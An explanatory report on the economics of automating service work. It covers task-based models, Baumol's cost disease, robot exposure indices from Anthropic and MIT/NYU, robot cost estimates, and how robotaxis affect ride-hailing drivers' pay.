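# Which service jobs resist automation: evidence from driving, food service, care and other human work

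## Why some jobs are harder to automate than others: the basic ideas

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before, and it has reached some kinds of work much sooner than others. Rising farm productivity cut agriculture from 41% of the US workforce in 1900 to 2% in 2000, and computers later took over much bookkeeping, filing and other clerical work. Automation has been slower to reach service jobs, and people still do most of the paid driving, cooking, cleaning, caring and teaching. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), by the economist David Autor, shows that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Three groups of service jobs grew over part of that period. Jobs in personal care, in food and cleaning, and in protective services each increased by more than 10% in the 1990s and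 again between 1999 and 2007.

Part of the explanation lies in engineering and part in money.

### Tasks and jobs

A job is made up of tasks, which are single pieces of work such as lifting a patient or taking an order. Machines take over individual tasks. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, counted 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, or about 18.5 per occupation. A restaurant server, for example, takes orders, carries plates, notices when customers are unhappy, settles the bill and wipes down the table. A tablet that takes orders does only the first of these tasks.

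Automating one task may reduce the number of people in a job without eliminating the job. If taking orders fills a quarter of the servers' hours and the restaurant sells the same number of meals, three servers can do the work of four once ordering is automated.

Autor uses construction as an example of a trade that has lost many tasks to machines but still needs workers. Cranes, excavators and nail guns do most of the heavy work, and a given building takes far fewer people than it did fifty years earlier, but nothing gets built without workers on site. They supply control and judgment, which become more valuable as the machinery grows more powerful, because a worker in a front-end loader can do much more good or harm in a day than one with a shovel. Only workers who can do the remaining tasks benefit. Wages will generally fall for someone who can handle a shovel but not an excavator.

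### Four questions about a machine

Judging whether a successful demonstration will lead to lost jobs involves four questions. Can a machine do the task at all? Is it cost-competitive, meaning that it costs no more than a worker for the same task, including installation, upkeep and supervision? Do firms buy and use it? And do workers then suffer displacement, meaning the loss of jobs, hours or pay?

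Exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment are different things, and one does not guarantee the next. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) makes much the same distinction. Exposure is the degree to which a given technology could do a job's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Most published rankings of "jobs at risk" measure exposure, and *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that such measures cannot predict how fast automation will spread.

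The answers to the first two questions can differ widely. Svanberg's group estimated the cost of automating visual tasks, such as checking goods for defects, and found that the tasks worth automating made up only about 23% of the wages paid for such work, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*. Li and colleagues, several of them from the same group, put the share at about 11% for firms that each build their own system. The later model works differently, so the two figures do not show a trend. Both are estimates of what would be worth automating, not records of what firms did, and they cover software that interprets images, which costs less than a robot that also has to act on what it sees.

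### When replacing a worker pays

For a single machine the comparison comes down to one line. Replacement pays when

yearly capital cost + yearly upkeep + yearly cost of remaining human supervision < yearly wages saved.

A hypothetical machine costs $60,000 and lasts five years. Its capital cost is $12,000 a year, ignoring interest. Upkeep adds $8,000, for a total of $20,000 a year. The worker whose tasks it takes over earns $38,000 a year.

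| Case | Yearly cost of machine | Wages saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 40% of the worker's time | $20,000 | $15,200 | Loses $4,800 |
| Saves 60% of the worker's time | $20,000 | $22,800 | Gains $2,800 |
| Saves 60%, but needs $5,000 of supervision | $25,000 | $22,800 | Loses $2,200 |
| Saves 40% of each of two workers on separate shifts | $20,000 | $30,400 | Gains $10,400 |

Without supervision, the machine breaks even if it frees about 53% of the worker's time. The local wage matters as much as the engineering, since at $50,000 a year, 40% would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the employer can turn freed time into lower pay costs. An employer with a single receptionist may free 40% of that person's day and save nothing, because someone must still sit at the desk.

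The comparison should also account for errors. Banerjee and colleagues add a cost for risk to both human workers and AI systems. For workers, it covers mistakes, absence and turnover. For an AI system, it covers unreliable results, rule violations and damage to the firm's reputation. A machine that is cheaper to run can therefore be more expensive overall once the firm includes the cost of its failures.

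Li and colleagues offer a reason why the supervision term often stays above zero. The accuracy of an AI system improves with more data, larger models and more computing, but each further gain costs more than the one before. Near-perfect performance may therefore be very expensive even when good performance is fairly cheap. A firm that minimises its costs will then often automate only what the system does well and pay a person to do the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that such partial automation is often permanent rather than a stage on the way to full automation.

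Their own results limit that conclusion. When one supplier can sell the same system to every firm in the economy, it spreads the development cost over all of them, and many more tasks become worth automating. Firms that adopt the system then typically automate the large majority of the task. Partial automation therefore seems most likely to last where each customer needs something different. Spreading the development cost helps less with robots, because a supplier can copy software almost for free but must build another arm for every kitchen.

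These costs also affect when tasks are automated. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises Svanberg's model, describes a burst of automation in tasks where it is already cost-effective, followed by a slower phase that depends on large falls in cost or new ways of doing business.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that much abstract reasoning is easier to automate than the perception and movement people manage without effort. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) recounts that computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems by 1965. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to such computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a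 table, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but someone had to type in the moves. Any machine built at the time to move the actual pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly died, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at seeing and moving. Because everyone has these abilities, nobody thinks of them as skills. Deliberate reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, though this wasn't apparent until there were computers to compare them with. He estimated that ordinary computers in 1991 were about a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic and about a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

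He did not think the difficulty was permanent. He expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients to arrive between about 2000 and 2010, and he estimated that they would need a billion computations per second. Computers passed that speed long ago, but the robots did not arrive on schedule, so raw computing power cannot have been the only obstacle. It did matter for some tasks, such as driving. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later review of these forecasts, he noted that robots began to manage fast long-distance driving in the 1990s, once the available computers had improved about a hundredfold.

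### Skills that people cannot explain

Autor argues that some tasks are hard to automate because nobody can write the instructions. A programmer writing a conventional program has to know every step of the task, but people break an egg on the edge of a bowl, or identify a bird from a glimpse, without being able to say how. Autor calls this limit on computers Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell". Autor prefers it to Moravec's version because it also explains why other tasks are easy for computers. People invented arithmetic and formal logic as sets of explicit rules, so programmers already had the instructions, which they lacked for balance, grip and common sense.

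Computers took over office work such as payroll, which follows rules that a programmer can write down. Service work such as cleaning a room or helping someone dress is different because workers must adapt to whatever they find, often while talking to the person they are serving. Most people can learn such work without long training, which keeps pay low even where machines cannot replace workers.

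One of the two ways engineers get around this problem is to make the workplace a structured environment, where objects and events are predictable. Robots install windshields in new cars on an assembly line, but technicians replace broken ones because each replacement is slightly different. Autor uses Amazon's warehouses as an example in between. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, supplied robots that slid under racks of shelves and carried them across a level floor to a person, who picked out the goods. This saved workers from walking to the shelves without requiring the robots to handle unfamiliar objects.

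The other way is machine learning, in which a program infers how to do a task from many examples. A programmer who defines a chair by its legs, seat and back will miss some chairs and include some tables, whereas a learning program can work from thousands of labelled pictures. In 2014 Autor judged the results inconsistent. Image recognition and language software have improved greatly since then, so a task is no longer hard to automate merely because nobody can write down the rules. The availability of examples now matters more, and office work leaves a vast digital record while wiping a table leaves almost none. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had AI models score some 19,000 tasks on data, tacit knowledge and two other factors, and found maintenance, farming and construction least exposed. Moravec's paradox was built into the scoring, however, so this is more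 an application of the idea than a test of it.

### Baumol's cost disease

A job that machines cannot do still feels the effects of machines elsewhere. Baumol's cost disease is the rise in the relative price of services whose productivity grows slowly while wages rise across the economy. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, derived it from two sectors. In one, output per hour stays constant at *a*. In the other it starts at *b* and grows at a rate *r*. Employers in both compete for the same workers, so both pay a wage that starts at *W* and grows with productivity in the improving sector. After *t* years the cost of one unit is

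- in the unchanging sector, *We^(rt)/a*, which rises without limit;
- in the improving sector, *W/b*, which stays the same.

Suppose a shirt and a haircut each cost $20, wages are the only cost, and productivity in making shirts grows 2% a year. After 35 years, that productivity has doubled (1.02 to the power of 35 is about 2), and wages in both jobs have doubled with it. A shirt now takes half the labour at twice the wage, so it still costs $20. A haircut takes as long as before, so it costs $40, even though the barber is no worse at the job. A customer whose wage has also doubled works the same amount of time as before to pay for it.

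Baumol thought some services were hard to provide with less labour because the labour is "an end in itself". A half-hour piece for five horns takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences don't want it played faster. Parents judge a school partly by how small its classes are. This idea is close to the human premium, the extra that some customers will pay to be served by a person.

How rising prices affect employment depends on demand elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. Where demand is inelastic, people keep buying and the service employs a growing share of the workforce. Baumol placed retailing and higher education in this group. Where demand is more elastic, the service shrinks into a luxury or customers do the work themselves. He expected this to happen to fine restaurants, as it already had to large houses that needed a staff to run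 them.

The model assumes that the nature of an activity determines how fast its productivity can grow. A robot barber would contradict that assumption. The cost disease also makes such a robot more attractive every year, because the wage it saves keeps rising. The hypothetical machine that saved 40% of the $38,000 spent on a worker lost money, but if wages rise 2% a year and the machine's own costs stay the same, it breaks even after about 14 years.

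### Cheaper services and the demand for workers

Automation can also raise employment in the trade it enters, because a cheaper service sells more. Suppose a machine cuts the labour in each restaurant meal by 20% and the price also falls by 20%. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, customers buy 40% more meals, and total work rises by 12% (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). If it is 0.5, they buy 10% more, and total work falls by 12%. Labour is usually only part of the price. If it makes up half, the price falls by only 10%, and sales must grow by 25%, an elasticity of 2.5, to keep employment from falling.

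*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) found that jobs in the American textile, steel and car industries grew alongside productivity for decades, because demand was at first highly elastic. Once buyers had about as much as they wanted, further productivity gains cut jobs. Productivity gains may similarly add jobs in some services and cut them in others. Cheaper taxi rides can draw passengers from buses and private cars, but people would have little reason to get more haircuts if the price halved, because their hair would grow no faster.

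The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposing effects of automation on demand for labour across the economy. Under the displacement effect, machines take over tasks and employers need less labour for them. Under the productivity effect, lower costs raise demand for output, and so for labour in the tasks people still do. New tasks for people also raise demand for labour. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they attribute the slower growth of US employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

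On this account, a barely profitable machine is the worst kind for workers. The hypothetical machine that saved 60% of a worker's time eliminated $22,800 in wages but left its owner only $2,800 better off, which allows almost no cut in price. Bessen objects, in VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling, so the speed of progress cannot explain why employment began to fall. His objection is persuasive for a single trade, where the elasticity of demand for the service is the better guide to employment.

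Wages can fall even where employment grows. Between 2000 and 2007, employment in the United States grew faster in manual service work than in any other broad group of jobs, but wages in that work generally fell. Autor's "strong hunch" is that wages fell because people who had lost clerical and factory jobs, or could no longer find them, moved into service work and competed with the workers already there.

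## How much physical work robots can do, and at what cost

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, gave 97% for cashiers, 94% for waiters and 89% for taxi drivers. Frey and Osborne first judged 70 occupations by hand, with the help of machine-learning researchers. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to the other occupations, based on nine O\*NET ratings that included manual dexterity, persuasion and caring for others. They estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

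Thirteen years later, American restaurants and shops still employ millions of waiters and cashiers. The estimate for taxi drivers has held up best, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities, though people still drive most taxis. Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible and set no firm date, so job numbers alone cannot prove them wrong. But the figure for waiters looks too high even on technical grounds, because no machine can yet do the whole job. Part of the problem was that they scored each occupation as a whole, whereas later studies have mostly rated tasks or abilities and added up the results.

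### Anthropic's robot exposure index

The most detailed estimate of how much physical work robots can do is Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff. The study covers about 19,000 O\*NET tasks in some 900 occupations. It defines a robot as any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes self-driving cars. Claude, Anthropic's language model, rated each physical task on a four-step scale according to where existing robots can do it. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff then weighted the tasks by the hours American workers spend on them.

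| Rating | What robots can do today | Share of US working time |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Cannot do the task | about 12% |
| E1 | Can do it only in a setting built for robots, such as an assembly line | 23% |
| E2 | Can do it in a fairly orderly place where people also work, such as a warehouse | 10% |
| E3 | Can do it where conditions change unpredictably, such as a street | 1% |
| Not rated | The task is not physical | 54% |

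Physical tasks take up 46% of working time, and robots can do about three-quarters of them in at least one kind of setting, which comes to 34% of all working hours. Two-thirds of those hours are in E1 settings, where someone must first arrange the workplace around the robot. In places no more orderly than a warehouse, robots can do 11% of all work, or about a quarter of physical work.

The distinction between settings matters more for services than for manufacturing, because home helps work in other people's houses and couriers have to use whatever stairs a building has. An E1 rating for one of their tasks means that a robot could do something similar somewhere other than where they work.

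Driving and warehouse jobs are among the most exposed to automation by robots. Nursing and general repair are among the least exposed, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled surroundings. Workers in exposed jobs are more likely than others to be men, and they tend to have less education and lower pay.

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also estimate that about 80% of working time is exposed to either robots or language models. Physical tasks make up at most 12 percentage points of the remaining 20, so at least 8 points are non-physical work. Anthropic describes the unexposed work as highly interpersonal or requiring physical skills that robots lack.

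### What the robots cost

Robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of tasks, measured by working time. Even for work that robots could do in at least some settings, they would be the cheaper choice for only about one hour in every hundred.

The Japanese translator 中村 (2026) explains in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* that Legate-Yang and Massenkoff added up the costs of purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. They then compared the yearly total with the cost of a person doing the same amount of work. The amount of work has to match because many robots are slow. A robot that costs $10 an hour and works at half a person's speed costs $20 for each hour of labour it replaces.

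A robot with cameras and AI software can make a weld, but a welder also moves heavy parts into position, climbs ladders to awkward places and checks the finished joint. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person, according to the Korean reporter 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. By contrast, robots can do 97% of a packer's work, which leaves little for a second machine or a person to do, and packing is among the jobs where robots can compete on cost.

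A welding shop could buy a robot for the welds and keep a worker for the other tasks. Li and colleagues expect this kind of partial automation to last.

The 0.3% is also a share of the hours that people work now. Where robots have been cheap enough for years, as in welding car bodies, manufacturers have already installed them and few human hours remain to count. The figure covers only the cheap automation that firms have not yet carried out, so its small size does not mean that robots rarely pay for themselves.

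Published hourly costs for robots vary widely, mostly because people count different things. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) compares an industry projection of $2 an hour in operating costs with a public filing that implies about $51 an hour for a robot on a single shift. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) gives a similar spread. The $51 figure comes from one filing and is weak evidence about robots in general, but the single shift raises a real difficulty, since a robot's hourly cost depends on how many hours it works.

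Most of a robot's costs are the same however long it works. The hypothetical machine in the previous section costs $20,000 a year, which is $10 an hour if it works 2,000 hours, $3.33 if it works 6,000 hours over three shifts, and $40 if it works only 500. Warehouses can run day and night, but restaurants are busiest at mealtimes and a household may have an hour of laundry a day, so a machine that is cheap in a warehouse can be far too expensive in a restaurant or home.

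### The forty-year forecast

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff calculate that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, it will take 40 years for robots to become the cheaper choice for 10% of work. This implies that robots would reach that share once they cost about 30% of what they cost now.

At an intermediate point, a 20% fall in price would raise the share from 0.3% to only 0.8%. The table shows when each level would be reached if prices fell faster, calculated from these figures. Only the 40-year figure is Anthropic's own forecast.

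| Yearly fall in robot prices | Years until 0.8% of work | Years until 10% of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 7 | 40 |
| 5% | about 4 | about 24 |
| 10% | about 2 | about 12 |
| 20% | 1 | between 5 and 6 |

The forecast is a poor guide to dates, because changing one assumption moves it from 40 years to 12. It is more useful for showing how far prices would have to fall. Robots would have to become about 70% cheaper, relative to the workers they replace, before a tenth of work was worth automating. Even then, people would still be cheaper for most of the work that robots can already do.

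Wages also affect the date. 中村 notes that the calculation holds wages and job content fixed. If Baumol's cost disease raised wages by 1% a year while robot prices fell by 3%, robot prices would reach the same ratio to wages after about 30 years.

There are also reasons to expect slower change. Halving the price of the hypothetical machine would cut its yearly cost by only 30%, from $20,000 to $14,000, because upkeep would stay the same. Installation is often a larger obstacle than price. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) cites earlier research showing that deployment costs and integration time remain major barriers relative to the cost of hardware. Firms also need people who can program and maintain the system.

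Better AI might reduce those costs. If a robot could handle new objects and places without weeks of programming, a restaurant could buy one without hiring an engineer. Some early evidence comes from Project Fetch, in which Anthropic randomly assigned teams of employees to use a robot with or without Claude's help. In a later round, the newest Claude models did much of the set-up largely on their own. They still struggled to make the robot move a beach ball precisely, and none of the tasks required designing low-level movement control, which is harder. This suggests that set-up costs could fall well before robots become dexterous.

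Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously could not. At that rate, it would take about 34 years for them to become able to do half of the physical work they can't do now. A breakthrough in general-purpose robot control would break the trend, and 中村 reports that the study also includes scenarios with faster progress. Regulation and customers' preferences could hold back adoption in any of these scenarios.

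Over the same 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs that were more exposed to robots. This correlation is consistent with robots displacing workers, but it cannot show how much of the decline they caused. Many of the exposed jobs were in factories, which also faced import competition and moved production abroad during that period.

### The MIT and NYU index

Unlike Anthropic's index, the one by Sartor and colleagues at MIT and New York University covers what robots might be able to do if current research succeeds, and it starts with abilities rather than tasks. They drew up a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and sensing touch, from 78 academic, industry and government documents. They paired each capability with each of the 52 human abilities listed in O\*NET, such as manual dexterity and oral expression. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, then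 rated how closely related the two were in each of the 832 pairs, on a scale from 0 to 4.

The model gave each pair 20 ratings, five in each of four roles, such as a robotics engineer and an occupational therapist. Sartor and colleagues averaged them and divided by four, so that every pair has a value *X* between 0 and 1. Fine manipulation and finger dexterity scored 1, and flying or swimming and finger dexterity scored 0. The total for an ability *a* is the sum over all the robot capabilities *c*:

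*R_a = Σ_c X_ca*

An occupation's score is the average of these totals, with more weight on the abilities that the job needs most. The weight *w* multiplies O\*NET's rating of how important the ability is (*IM*, out of 5) by the level at which the job requires it (*LV*, out of 7):

*w_a = (IM_a / 5) × (LV_a / 7)*

*raw score = Σ_a (R_a × w_a) / Σ_a w_a*

Suppose there were only two abilities, with a total of 10 for manual dexterity and 4 for oral expression. A job with a weight of 0.4 on dexterity and 0.2 on expression would score (0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) / 0.6 = 8. With the weights reversed, it would score 6. Sartor and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the average occupation scores 0 and each unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations' scores vary.

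They compared the results with an established index of exposure to language models that was built the same way. The table gives both scores for the groups that contain most of the jobs in later sections, and for construction and repair as a comparison.

| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving goods | 1.01 | −0.73 |
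| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Cleaning and maintenance of buildings and grounds | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare support, including nursing assistants | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service, including childcare | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support, including bank tellers | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sales, including cashiers | −1.00 | 0.62 |
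| Community and social service, including counsellors | −1.04 | 0.89 |
| Education and libraries | −1.45 | 1.02 |

The two rankings of job families are almost exact opposites, with a rank correlation of −0.93 across all 22 families (−1 would be a perfectly reversed order). This is partly because both indices divide each job among the same abilities, so a job with more weight on physical abilities must have less on verbal and reasoning ones. Even so, healthcare support and personal care are exceptions. They are about average on the robot index and somewhat below average on the language model index, so neither technology stands out as the obvious threat to them.

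Robot exposure is higher where pay and required education are lower, and it is more strongly linked to education than to pay. About 18% of workers are in industries highly exposed to robots, compared with 43% for AI software.

### Why the two indices disagree about repair work

Repair jobs score nearly one standard deviation above average in the MIT and NYU index. In Anthropic's index, general repair is one of the areas where robots can do very little of the work.

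The indexes disagree because they measure different things. To replace a worn part, a mechanic has to reach into a machine, feel whether a bolt is turning and use several tools. This work draws on abilities such as manual dexterity, and robotics researchers are working on closely related capabilities. The MIT and NYU score is therefore high, whether or not any robot can yet do the work. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff ask whether a robot has demonstrated the task, or one close to it, and for most repairs no robot has.

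Scoring capabilities one at a time overstates how much work robots can do. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that their index cannot represent a task that needs several capabilities at once. If a robot succeeds at each of a repair's four steps 80% of the time, it will finish the whole repair only about 41% of the time, which is too unreliable for a garage. Almost every physical job in a home or a restaurant combines steps in this way.

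For the next few years, Anthropic's index is the better guide because firms can only buy robots that exist. The MIT and NYU index is more informative about where a breakthrough in general-purpose robots would have the widest effects. It points to repair and building work as well as driving. Sartor and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on where automation could reach, but scores in standard deviations do not translate into hours or jobs. The measure is therefore more useful for ranking exposure than for setting a limit on the total.

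### How reliable the ratings are

Both indices rely on ratings by AI models. Sartor and colleagues compared theirs with a survey of people and found that the model's ratings had a similar order but the wrong level, so they advise using their scores only as a ranking. If Claude has the same weakness, Anthropic's finding that driving is more exposed than nursing would still hold, but its figures of 34% and 0.3% would be unreliable. Claude also estimated working times and costs, so an error in one step can carry over into the next.

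Human ratings have problems too, because they take a lot of expert time and can still be wrong. *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert*, an earlier project, had AI experts label O\*NET tasks on a four-step scale from "not automatable today" to "completely automatable today". Each expert saw the five most important tasks of five occupations, and the project gathered 4,599 labels. Rating 19,000 tasks several times each this way would take far more expert time. Frey and Osborne also relied on specialists' judgments, and they still gave waiters a 94% chance of being automated.

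The use of demonstrations raises another doubt. A video of a robot clearing a table shows that it succeeded once, possibly after many attempts, but not how reliably it would work on a busy evening. A robot that does a task 200 times a day with a 95% success rate will fail ten times a day, and each failure may require a person to step in. 中村 reports that when Claude had no demonstration of a task, it sometimes inferred what robots could do from similar tasks. Both practices would tend to make the 34% figure too high. Progress since the ratings would make it too low, though on the historical trend of 2% a year that error grows slowly.

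Anthropic also has an interest in the subject because it sells AI models. A finding that 80% of work is exposed to robots or language models is good publicity for them, but the company might equally want to reassure people that robots will not take their jobs soon. Svanberg's group at MIT also found a gap between what is possible and what is worth paying for, in software that interprets images, so the evidence for such a gap does not come only from Anthropic. The estimate of its size for robots rests largely on Anthropic's study, and an independent estimate using prices that robot buyers paid would be a better test than another round of AI ratings.

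### Language models in physical jobs

There are records of how people use language models, but not robots. In a March 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory combined O\*NET tasks, estimates of what language models could do, and data on how people use Claude into a measure they call observed exposure. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, had none. Teachers are partly exposed, because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom.

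Even in office work, observed exposure to AI was far below theoretical exposure. For computing jobs, the observed figure was 33% and the theoretical one 94%. Slow adoption could explain the gap, but the theoretical figure may also be too high. According to Briefly's *How did Anthropic measure AI's "theoretical capabilities" in the job market?*, Kyle Orland of Ars Technica objects that this figure comes from old speculation about where AI would make people more productive, with no testing of current models.

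Ratings of actual output give a more direct measure. Sartor and colleagues use an earlier study in which experienced workers judged whether a language model's answers were good enough to use without editing. On that basis, models could complete 12% of tasks in construction and 52% in computing. The study pooled 41 models released between 2023 and 2025, so today's models would do better. Most of the gap arises because text-based systems can attempt fewer of the tasks in construction, and a better language model still could not do physical work such as laying bricks.

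A zero for observed exposure does not prove that nobody in the job uses AI. The usage data cover only Claude, and a cook might use another chatbot to plan a menu. Users whom Anthropic (2026) began surveying in April 2026 reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed measure suggested. A nationally representative survey by Bick and colleagues, summarised in Apollo (2026), found that in over 80% of occupations, more than a fifth of workers used generative AI. Existing exposure measures explained only about half of the variation in which workers used it, and much of the rest came from differences between individuals. The measures therefore predict poorly who will use software that anyone with a phone can try, and adopting a robot requires much more from the buyer.

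## Taxi and ride-hailing drivers

Automation has gone further in taxi driving than in any other service job. Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, operate on ordinary city streets, where conditions change unpredictably. The largest American operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tesla has a smaller service, and Baidu runs one called Apollo Go in China. Robotaxis compete with taxis and with ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft, which match passengers with self-employed drivers who use their own cars.

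### The spread of robotaxis

Waymo completed about 700,000 rides in 2023 and more than 4 million in 2024, according to Hall's *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (2026). In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) takes the California numbers from the company's filings with the state regulator. The table compares the last two quarters. Its second-quarter totals for rides and miles are calculated from the changes Hubbard reports.

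| Waymo in California | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | about 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | about 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions, including minor contact | 291 | 201 |

Rides fell slightly over the summer, partly because Waymo had taken its cars off freeways and returned them only gradually from the end of July. But the cars drove 18% more miles, and most of the extra miles were empty. Empty miles use electricity and wear out the cars without bringing in fares. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new areas, but the reason isn't in the filings.

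Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. It plans to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report summarised in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Meeting the first target would double the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo was then serving 15 cities in eight states and giving more than half a million paid rides a week, or about 18 per car per day. Later that month, it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

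Robotaxi fleets are still small compared with the workforce. Taxi and ride-hailing services account for more than 830,000 American jobs (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023, *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*). If 20,000 robotaxis each did the work of three drivers, they would replace about 7% of those jobs.

The local effects can be much larger. The data company YipitData estimated that robotaxis took 15% of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (cited in Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). In a survey by USC Schaeffer, a research centre in Los Angeles, however, only 5% of the county's residents had taken a robotaxi in the past year, against 28% who had taken a ride-hailing car with a driver.

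Apollo Go expanded faster in the Chinese city of Wuhan than Waymo did in San Francisco, and it covers a larger area. In *A Comparative Study of Robotaxi Implementation in San Francisco and Wuhan*, Lin, Dong and Tang (2025) attribute this mainly to government policy and support, not to better technology. Robotaxis also carry a risk that human drivers don't, because a single software fault can stop many cars at once. In April 2026 several Apollo Go cars stopped in moving traffic, causing congestion and collisions. The authorities' preliminary finding was a system malfunction, according to GMT Eight's *Robotaxi Glitch Sparks Traffic Chaos in Wuhan, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026).

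### Drivers' pay in American cities

Most of the American evidence comes from Gridwise, a company whose app lets drivers track their work on several platforms. Its latest comparison, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, compares the second quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. Two earlier comparisons appear in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* and *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. All three compare human drivers in cities with robotaxis with human drivers across the country.

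| Period | Cities with robotaxis | Nationwide benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay down 3.8% in Phoenix, 4.7% in Los Angeles, 5.3% in Austin and 6.9% in San Francisco | Hourly pay up 1.0% |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | Trips per hour down 5.3%; hourly pay down 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix | Trips per hour down 2.6%; hourly pay up 1.8% |
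| Second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | Platforms' fee rate down 17.6%; San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings up 16% | Fee rate up 6.9% |

In San Francisco, the median fee that Uber or Lyft keeps from a passenger's payment fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, while the median price for passengers stayed at $16.95. If drivers received the whole difference, their share of a typical fare rose by about 11%. The rest of the 16% increase must have come from other sources, such as bonuses or extra trips.

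Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data in Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026).

These seemingly contradictory results can all be true, because they cover different periods and measure different things. Pay in San Francisco could have fallen in 2025 and recovered by mid-2026 as the platforms cut their fees. A driver whose hourly pay falls by 5% can still earn 16% more in a quarter by working 22% more hours. Average earnings can also rise when nobody earns more. If three drivers make $12,000 a quarter and a fourth makes $4,000, the average is $10,000. If the fourth quits, the average rises to $12,000.

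The platforms' response may explain the difference between the two Californian cities. The fee rate fell by 46% in San Francisco but by only 3% in Los Angeles, so drivers in Los Angeles gained much less from lower fees to offset any loss of trips.

None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of robotaxis, and Gridwise warns that its latest analysis cannot separate that effect from other changes in each market. In Austin, for example, hourly pay had fallen further than in Phoenix, even though Austin had only about 100 Waymo cars in the summer of 2025. Drivers in both cities were also spending a slightly larger share of their time with passengers, a share that should fall if robotaxis were taking their customers. In Los Angeles, protests reduced Waymo's ridership in the summer of 2025 and may well have reduced Uber's too.

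A better test would check whether pay fell most in the cities with the most robotaxis. This is difficult because Waymo keeps the size of its fleet in each city secret, as Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Drivers who install an app to track their earnings may also work longer hours than the average driver, or choose their trips more carefully.

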